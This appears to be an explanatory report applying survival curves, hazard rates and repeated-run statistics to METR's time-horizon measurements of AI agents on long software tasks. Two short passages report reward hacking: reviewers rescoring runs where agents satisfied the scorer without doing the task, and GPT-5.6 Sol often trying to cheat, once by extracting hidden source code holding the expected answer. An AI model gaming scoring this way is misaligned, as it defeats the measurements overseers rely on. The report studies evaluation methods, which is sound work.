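# Forecasting AI agent failure over long tasks with reliability engineering models

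## What do time horizons and hazard rates measure?

Reliability engineering is the study of how and when things fail. Engineers estimate how long a pump, a circuit or a computer program will work before it fails, and how much testing and repair will extend that time. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that carries out a task over many steps without a person guiding each one. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so reliability engineering is a natural starting point for predicting how often they will fail.

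Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. A prospective user can't work out from this alone how often the agent will succeed on a 1-hour or 64-hour task, or how much better next year's version will be. Success at other lengths depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length, and the 16-hour figure is only one point on it. The performance of next year's version depends on how fast agents improve.

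Most of the data come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses this definition.

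The measurement starts with a set of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 of them from three collections:

- HCAST: 97 varied software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench: 7 machine learning research problems, each rated at 8 hours.
- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA): 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds.

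One of the shortest tasks takes a person about 3 seconds and is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An 8-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

Every METR task is self-contained, forms a single coherent piece of work, and has a test of success that a computer can apply. METR does not count a thousand 1-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

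Next, METR assigns each task a human time. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which is the n-th root of the product of n times. Successful attempts of 30 and 120 minutes give a human time of 60 minutes, whereas an ordinary average would give 75. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Experts estimated 29 percent of the human times in the 228-task suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied.

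METR's analysis treats these human times as exact, which they are not. Of the 558 attempts Kwa and colleagues collected on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. Some of the people who failed would presumably have finished if they had kept going, so leaving them out probably makes tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failed attempts and found horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. It also found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

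Task length also depends on who does the task, and the contractors start each one unfamiliar with the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A 2-hour task in METR's data therefore takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and possibly much less for someone who already knows the project.

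METR then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that supplies the tools and manages the sequence of steps, and makes six independent runs at each task. Kwa and colleagues made about eight. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set a threshold that represents human performance and count any lower score as a failure. Reviewers also check for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task, and rescore any runs where they find it.

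The only outcome the calculation includes is whether the agent succeeded or failed. It leaves out how far the agent got, which step went wrong and how long it ran.

Finally, the researchers fit a curve. For each agent they run a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time, so that the step from 1 hour to 2 hours counts for as much as the step from 8 to 16. The formula that Kwa and colleagues use amounts to

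S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks with human time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β is a slope that sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. At t = h the fraction equals one half whatever β is, which is why h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon sits at h / 4^(1/β). With β = 1 that is a quarter of h. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and about 0.77, though researchers disagree about how far to trust the curve at 80 percent and above.

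Many tasks belong to groups of similar tasks, called families, so the regression gives each task in a large family less weight. To compute the confidence interval, the researchers randomly resample families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculate the horizon each time. The horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite, because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI.

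The predicted success rate is an average over tasks that take humans the same amount of time. Nguyen and Fithian define it formally as the expected result on a task drawn at random from all those with human time t, so a horizon describes an agent together with a particular population of tasks. The agent need not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR looked at an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

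### Larger suites and the current level

The original 170 tasks, now known as Time Horizon 1.0, date from March 2025. METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly where a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks rated at 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of those 31 had measured rather than estimated human times.

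Agents soon reached the limit of what the longer suite could reliably measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

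To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the regression needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, including a good number that the agent usually fails. But an agent with a horizon of 16 hours or more passes most of the tasks in the 1.1 suite. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. Above that length, the position of the curve depends on a few dozen tasks, most of them with estimated human times, so a handful of different results can shift the horizon by many hours.

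The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is wide enough to matter in practice. With a slope of 1, the low end of 5.3 hours implies 84 percent success on 1-hour tasks and 8 percent on 64-hour tasks. The high end of 66 hours implies 99 percent and 51 percent. The data are therefore compatible with an agent that nearly always fails on 64-hour tasks and with one that succeeds about half the time.

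METR responded with a new task suite, Time Horizon 2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the accompanying update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Some of the new tasks have estimated human times far longer than any in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the update, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week (roughly 40 hours), crediting the figure to The Information. The figure has no confidence interval, and human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so it gives a rough level but is too imprecise to anchor a curve.

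Long time horizons are also harder to interpret. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An agent with a 3-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or a person who gets none. The data could not show which, because no task in the suite at that time involved a back-and-forth with a human. The November update added some open-ended tasks that people had to grade. Faisal reports that in one of them, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own use, and staff judged none of the designs good enough.

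### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

Reliability engineers describe failure during use with a survival curve. For a pump, S(t) is the probability that it still works after t hours. For an agent, S(t) is the probability of getting through t units of a task without a fatal failure, meaning a mistake the run does not recover from. Nobody observes this probability directly, so the success rate on tasks that take humans time t serves as a proxy. METR's fitted curve is one way to estimate that rate.

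The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Suppose the agent from the beginning of this section has a hazard of 4.2 percent per hour, the same in every hour. It gets through the first hour with probability 0.958, through two hours with probability 0.958 × 0.958, and through 16 hours with a probability of about one half. Engineers usually let the unit of time shrink towards zero and write the constant-hazard curve as

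S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T)

where λ is the hazard rate (here 0.043 per hour) and T = ln 2 / λ is the half-life, the task length at which success falls to one half when the hazard rate is constant. The word has the same meaning as in radioactive decay. With a half-life of 16 hours, success is 50 percent at 16 hours, 25 percent at 32 and about 6 percent at 64.

METR's log-logistic curve goes through the same point and then parts company. With a slope of 1, the two compare as follows.

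| Human time | Success with constant hazard | Success on log-logistic curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

At 1 hour, the difference would be hard to detect without a great many runs. At 64 hours, the log-logistic curve predicts about three times as many successes as the other, because its hazard falls as tasks get longer. The hazard is 5.9 percent in the first hour, 3.0 percent in the 17th, and 1.2 percent in the 65th.

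Any such calculation depends on assumptions about how failures relate to one another. Steps or runs are independent if one failing does not change the chance that another fails. The multiplication above requires independent steps. If each 16-hour stretch of a task carries an even chance of failure and the stretches are independent, an agent gets through four of them one time in 16. Similarly, if runs are independent, six attempts at a task with an even chance of success will all succeed one time in 64. In its simplest form, METR's regression treats all runs as independent once the human time is known. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the success curves may still be right. A curve can have the correct average at each length even when results on the same task are correlated. However, the probability that all six runs succeed depends directly on that correlation.

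Stationarity means that the failure process keeps the same parameters over the period or range of task lengths being forecast. This is a weaker condition than a constant hazard, because a hazard that falls with task length is still stationary in this sense if the same h and β describe it at 1 hour and at 64 hours. Stationarity does not hold if tasks above some length involve a kind of difficulty that shorter ones lack, such as coordinating with other people, or if the provider changes the model during the period.

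### Human time as the clock

The hours in all these formulas are human hours, meaning the time a person would take to do the task. A hazard of 4.2 percent per hour therefore applies to each human hour of work, not each hour that the agent runs, and a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can be left alone for 16 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would work by trial and error. If an agent does a 16-hour task in 4 hours, one human hour corresponds to 15 minutes of its running time. This ratio changes with the model, the task and the setup.

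An engineer who tests a hundred pumps and records the hour at which each one stops can calculate what share of the pumps that lasted ten hours failed in the eleventh. METR's success data don't allow this calculation, because each run contributes only one result for the whole task. METR also doesn't observe any task at two lengths. The 8-hour trading-tool problem, for example, has no 1-hour version. The success rates at 1 hour and 8 hours therefore come from different tasks, which may differ in much more than length.

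In the original suite, the type of task changes with its length. Almost all tasks under a minute are single-step SWAA tasks, while longer ones come mainly from HCAST, where the agent has to act in a computer environment. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two collections. The change in task type is a more likely explanation than a burst of failures at around the one-minute mark, which is how the jump would appear if the results were read as a survival curve.

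The falling hazard in the table is open to a similar doubt, because two different explanations would produce the same success rates at each task length. An agent that has worked correctly for 16 hours may be less likely to go wrong in the next hour. Or the long tasks that agents complete may be unusually easy for them, and the hazard within any one task may never fall.

### Longer tasks and later versions

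Survival models are used to predict a fixed agent version's success at one task length, such as 1 hour or 64 hours, from its results at other lengths. They include the constant-hazard model, the Weibull model, whose hazard can rise or fall with length, and the log-logistic curve. Frailty models also allow tasks of the same length to differ in how hard they are for the agent.

Predicting how next year's agent will perform means forecasting change across a series of versions. Engineers built software reliability growth models for a comparable situation, in which developers test a program and repair the faults they find. These models describe how failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of testing or use, falls as repairs accumulate. METR's chart, in which time horizons double every few months, also shows change across versions. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates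 play no part in estimating the horizons. Each agent has its own estimate, and the trend appears only when the estimates are plotted against release date.

Even with a forecast of a later version's time horizon, we still need a survival curve to estimate its chance of success on a particular job. Suppose the next version has a horizon of 32 hours instead of 16. The success rate on 64-hour tasks would rise from 6 to 25 percent under a constant hazard, but from 20 to 33 percent on the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.

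Comparing versions also requires a fixed set of tasks, and METR's has changed. When METR re-estimated several older models on the 1.1 suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise. The confidence intervals are wide, but the new estimates make progress look much faster, because GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones.

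## Does success fall at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

The simplest survival curve for an agent has a constant hazard, so the half-life alone determines the success rate at every task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that METR's agents roughly follow such a curve. He changed his position in February 2026, after a refit of METR's data pointed to a hazard that falls as tasks get longer.

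### From a chain of steps to a half-life

Suppose a task is a chain of n equal steps and the agent has to get every one of them right. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, the chance of completing the task is p^n. If each step takes a person d hours, a task of t hours has t/d steps, and

S(t) = p^(t/d) = 2^(−t/h), with h = d × ln 2 / (−ln p)

where h is the half-life. Take an agent with a half-life of 16 hours and divide its work into 15-minute steps. A 16-hour task then has 64 steps, and for an even chance of finishing, each step has to succeed 98.9 percent of the time. Halving the failure rate per step, from about 1.1 to 0.54 percent, doubles the half-life to 32 hours.

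Ord points out that under a constant hazard only the total human time matters, so the steps can differ in length. An hour's work carries the same risk whether it is one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which explains how an agent can manage a day's work but not two days' work, even though the second day is no harder than the first.

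A constant hazard also means that an agent's chance of failing in the next stretch of work doesn't depend on how much it has already done. Ord calls this surprising for agents that reason, since one might expect early work to make later work safer or more fragile.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. Solving S(t) = p gives t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the ratio of the horizons at success rates p and q is ln(p)/ln(q). The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 of it. The agent with a 16-hour half-life has an 80 percent horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes.

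Ord used the ratio to calculate that if horizons double every seven months, as METR first estimated, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50 percent horizon does. On the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which would shorten the delay to about seven months.

### How well the half-life fitted METR's data

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and compared them by eye with METR's log-logistic curves. The exponential curves fit better for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall. Ord preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one free parameter rather than two, and asked for a formal statistical test.

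Ord's essay includes one numerical check, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on METR's chart. The model had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80 percent horizon would be 19 minutes, but METR had estimated 15. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

People did not follow the exponential as closely. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would reduce that to 25 percent at 3 hours, about 6 percent at 6 hours and 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the slower decline may come from pooling people of different ability. Weaker people rarely succeed at long tasks, so most successes there come from the strongest, and the pooled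 curve falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person's hazard is constant. Ord adds in a footnote that pooling tasks of unequal difficulty could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents fail long tasks because these contain many subtasks, failing any one subtask means failing the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering. METR's results can't confirm this, because they record only whether the whole task succeeded. Ord claimed only that something like a constant hazard seemed roughly true on one suite of tasks. Whether it held on others was unknown. AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds and easily does some rote calculations that would take people weeks, so the time a task takes people could never explain all of an agent's failures.

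### Curves with a changing hazard

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), with hazard (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1)

The scale s is the task length at which success has fallen to 37 percent. The shape κ determines how the hazard changes with task length. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. Above 1 the hazard rises with length, as it does for machine parts that wear out, and below 1 it falls. A κ fitted to success rates on many different tasks describes the pooled hazard across them. The 50 percent horizon h is s × (ln 2)^(1/κ), so the success rate at task length t is also 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

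METR's log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), has the hazard

(β/h) × (t/h)^(β−1) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If β is 1 or less, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. If β is above 1, it rises to a peak before falling. On very long tasks the hazard approaches β/t, so doubling the length roughly halves it.

Here is what several of these curves predict for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

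| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.9 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | Log-logistic, β = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 94% | 88% | 78% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 82% | 74% | 66% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 9% | 20% | 31% | 24% |

For a given 50 percent horizon, a lower κ means more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. With κ = 0.6, the agent has a 12 percent chance of failing in the first hour, 2.5 percent in the 17th and 1.5 percent in the 65th. The Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and the log-logistic curve with β = 0.84 stay within four percentage points of each other at all four lengths, so distinguishing them would take a lot of data.

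### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted both the Weibull and the log-logistic curve to METR's results for each AI model, and for people. The fitted shape κ was below 1 in every case, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. It showed no clear trend as models improved, but the scale lengthened by orders of magnitude.

Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so their scores differed only in fit. The Weibull fit better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for the other seven. Hamilton warned that the Weibull's two parameters are correlated and that the data are limited, especially for early models that failed almost every task beyond the shortest ones.

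In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord accepted the result because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, since a curve that contains the exponential as a special case always fits at least as well. Ord now recommends the Weibull over the exponential for estimating success far from the 50 percent horizon, and slightly favours it over the log-logistic because it seems more plausible before seeing the data. The data don't favour either of these two curves, though their estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ by a factor of 20.

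The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all attempted largely the same tasks, and anything peculiar to those tasks would push κ in the same direction for all of them. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), which examines METR's own methods, describes two such problems. The first is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. A few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, and a Weibull fit represents them as a hazard that starts high and then falls.

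The second problem is error in the human times. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. If some tasks labelled as 8 hours really take 2, and some labelled as 2 hours really take 8, success will appear to fall more gradually with length than it does. To gauge the effect, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to human times with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons from the Weibull fit imply a κ of about 0.5 before this correction and 0.66 after it. The correction is very uncertain, since adding a similar amount of noise sometimes left the 50 percent horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, it suggests that mislabelled task lengths explain some, but not all, of the apparent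 fall in the hazard.

The comparison with people is even less reliable. METR says its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the κ of 0.37 may reflect how METR ran the human trials as much as how people make mistakes.

Hamilton's finding that the scale changed while κ stayed roughly the same fits METR's original data, in which the 50 and 80 percent horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. If κ is fixed, lengthening the scale multiplies every horizon by the same factor. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the version of Ord's essay on Forethought's website, states that dividing the hazard by some factor at all lengths multiplies every horizon by that same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true for a constant hazard but not in general. On a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, halving the hazard at every length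 multiplies all the horizons by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, and doubling the horizons requires cutting the hazard by only about a third. So a doubling of METR's horizons corresponds to a halving of the hazard only if the hazard is constant.

### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did not behave as Ord expected. Its original 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded at that point, but its original 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). A constant hazard would have put the 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes.

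On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon is 0.32^(1/κ), so it depends only on κ. With κ = 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would be about 44 minutes, and with the human value of 0.37 it would be about 14 minutes. The reported 27 minutes implies a κ of 0.48. Ord had therefore expected the fit to show a more human-like κ for this model. Instead, Hamilton's estimate of κ was similar to those for other AI models, and the scale resembled the human one. Ord was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise.

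Much of the discrepancy disappears on METR's larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated 50 percent horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 42 minutes on these tasks, which correspond to a κ of 0.56. METR's fitting method had also exaggerated the discrepancy. Until March 2026, its regression penalized steep slopes, which METR later described as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which generally lowered 80 percent horizons and raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models.

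Another reason not to treat the 80 percent horizon as a separate measurement is that METR's curve has only two parameters, so its upper and lower ends can't move independently. If an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes shallower, and METR notes that this can lower the 80 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's weak result at 80 percent may partly reflect its successes on long tasks.

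### Testing the ratio on newer models

METR's corrected method gives horizons at both success rates for four models from the first half of 2026. The table shows the ratio of each model's two horizons and the Weibull shape that would produce the same ratio.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Equivalent κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |
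| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | at most 0.69 |
| Constant hazard | | | 0.32 | 1 |

All four ratios are below 0.32, but that threshold is slightly too strict. METR reads both horizons off a fitted log-logistic curve, which can give a lower ratio even if the hazard is constant. When the log odds of success are plotted against the log of human time, as in METR's regression, a constant-hazard curve has a slope of 1 for very short tasks, 1.39 at the half-life, and more for longer tasks. A log-logistic curve fitted to enough constant-hazard data would therefore have a slope of at least 1, which means a ratio of at least 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro meets this lower threshold, but the other three models don't.

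How far Claude Opus 4.6 departs from a constant hazard depends on a small part of the data. METR recalculated the model's horizons as though it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon was then about 0.23, close to what a constant hazard allows. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 12 hours should fail only about 1.4 percent of the time on a 15-minute task. Failures on short tasks are therefore strong evidence against a constant hazard if they are the agent's own mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they come from unclear instructions or faulty scoring. METR also capped the success rate at 99.5 percent for all tasks, to allow for a small rate of random failure, and this barely changed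 the ratio.

Other ways of analysing METR's results produce quite different 80 percent horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, then averaged over tasks of the same length. This put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at 0.8 minutes, against METR's 15. In the comments on the post, a statistician who works with METR described a similar analysis that gave recent AI models 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two analyses probably differed largely because they handled tasks with only estimated human times differently. Because the estimates vary this much, a ratio for any one AI model can't establish the shape of the curve.

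The test can't yet be extended to the newest models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more frequent cheating attempts than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50 percent horizon is about 11 hours if such attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

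### Human minutes are not equally hard

All the curves so far assume that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with human time, or with its logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 26 AI models. Their first model keeps METR's regression but replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

log(S/(1 − S)) = α − β × f(log t)

where α is an AI's ability and β is a slope shared by all the AIs. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, and the only constraint on its direction is that difficulty can't fall as human time rises. A second model also lets individual tasks be harder or easier than f predicts.

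In both models, f is close to a straight line over most of the range and almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that extending its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

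They checked that the flat stretch was not a quirk of the fit by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curves on four groups and predicting results on the fifth. Both new models scored better than a version of METR's regression on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, whose horizons are well above the flat stretch, all three curves are nearly the same.

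This is a problem for any hazard stated per human minute. A hypothetical agent might succeed on 52 percent of 2-minute tasks, 48 percent of 30-minute tasks and 22 percent of 2-hour tasks. Read as a survival curve, these rates imply a 28 percent chance of failure in each of the first two minutes, about 0.3 percent per minute for the next 28, and then about 0.9 percent per minute. Exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves can't reproduce this fall and later rise. An exponential hazard is constant, a Weibull hazard can only rise, fall or stay constant throughout, and a log-logistic hazard can rise and then fall but never the reverse.

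The sudden drop in hazard after two minutes may have nothing to do with how agents work. METR's tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes may just happen to be about equally hard for AI. A half-life is still a convenient summary, but over that range it exaggerates progress. If an agent's half-life rises from 3 minutes to 30, its hazard per human minute falls to one tenth, but its success rates on most tasks may have changed much less.

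### How well the curves predict

METR compared many of these curves by removing one task family at a time, refitting each curve to the remaining results and predicting how each AI would do on the missing family. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual log-logistic curve. The best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every AI, where only the 50 percent horizon could differ. METR's figures for that version imply a slope of about 0.84 and an 80 percent horizon about 0.19 times the 50 percent horizon.

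That result partly supports Ord's original preference for simplicity, because one number per agent is enough and estimating a separate slope for each mostly adds noise. But the best shared slope is lower than a constant hazard implies. METR also did not include the exponential curve in the comparison, so how well that curve predicts success on unseen tasks is still unknown.

For an agent like Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve change the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. Within the range of the data, the curves adequately describe how average success falls with task length, and the average hazard generally declines, apart from the irregularity around 2 to 30 minutes. The 1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond that point. Even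 a good fit doesn't show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises within any one task.

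## Are repeated attempts at the same task independent?

A success curve gives the chance that one run succeeds on a task of a given length. Someone who runs the same task several times also needs to know the chance that all the runs succeed and the chance that at least one does. Both probabilities depend on how strongly the outcomes of those runs are correlated.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 2-hour tasks. It may have a 50 percent chance of success on each task, or it may always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. A benchmark with one run per task would show 50 percent in both cases. But a second attempt would succeed on half of the failed tasks in the first case and on none of them in the second.

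### How often runs agree

GPT-5 falls between these extremes on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, with about a third always successes, a third always failures and a third mixed. Suppose it has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, and that runs of any one task are independent. Its overall success rate is then 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 50 percent. For two runs of the same task, the chances are

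- both succeed: 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12, or 42 percent
- at least one succeeds: 1/3 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 7/12, or 58 percent

If every run had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the figures would be 25 and 75 percent instead. The gap widens with more runs.

| Runs of the same task | All succeed, GPT-5 example | All succeed, independent at 50% | At least one succeeds, GPT-5 example | At least one succeeds, independent at 50% |
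|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 35% | 6% | 65% | 94% |
| 6 | 34% | 2% | 66% | 98% |

The runs in this example are independent given the task, meaning that if we know which task it is, one result doesn't help us predict the next. When we pool the tasks, the runs are no longer independent, because a success is evidence that the agent can do the task. The chance that a second run of the same task succeeds rises to 83 percent after a success and drops to 17 percent after a failure.

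More generally, let p be the agent's success rate on a particular task. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is the average of p² across tasks, which equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. In the example, that is 0.25 + 0.17. Squaring the average gives the right answer only if the variance is zero, which means all the tasks are equally hard for the agent.

Six runs are too few to show that an agent always succeeds on a task. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent will pass all six runs 53 percent of the time, so with more attempts GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks it solved in every run.

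Nguyen and Fithian grouped all the runs in METR's dataset by AI and task, then counted how many groups were unanimous, meaning that all the runs succeeded or all failed. Their fitted curves predict that about 60 percent would be unanimous if runs were independent given how long the task takes a human. The actual figure was 83 percent. Even the prediction is high, because the dataset pairs old and new AIs with tasks of every length, so many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the AI attempting them.

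When runs of the same task tend to agree, repeating the task also adds less to a time horizon estimate. In the GPT-5 example, the correlation between two runs of the same task is 2/3. By the usual formula for correlated samples, six runs of one task then give about as much information about the average success rate as 1.4 runs on separate tasks. Adding new tasks would therefore improve the estimate much more than repeating the same ones.

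Runs may agree for reasons other than differences between tasks, such as a server fault shared by runs launched together. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for such effects by grouping METR's runs into batches by start time. If something temporary affects a whole batch, two runs from the same batch should both succeed more often than two runs from different batches. Zhao estimated the extra correlation within batches at −0.04 on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.09, and at 0.01 on the original suite. But the test is weak, detecting a true extra correlation of 0.1 in only 5 to 13 percent of simulations. It also can't detect a cause that affects every batch equally.

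### Measuring agreement with pass^k

The standard measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. It became common through τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and its estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

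*AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2 percent. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that figure is too pessimistic. If the true success rate is 80 percent and the runs are independent, the chance is 0.8^8, or 17 percent. With ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 percent, so it is nearly useless for a single task, although it is right on average over many tasks.

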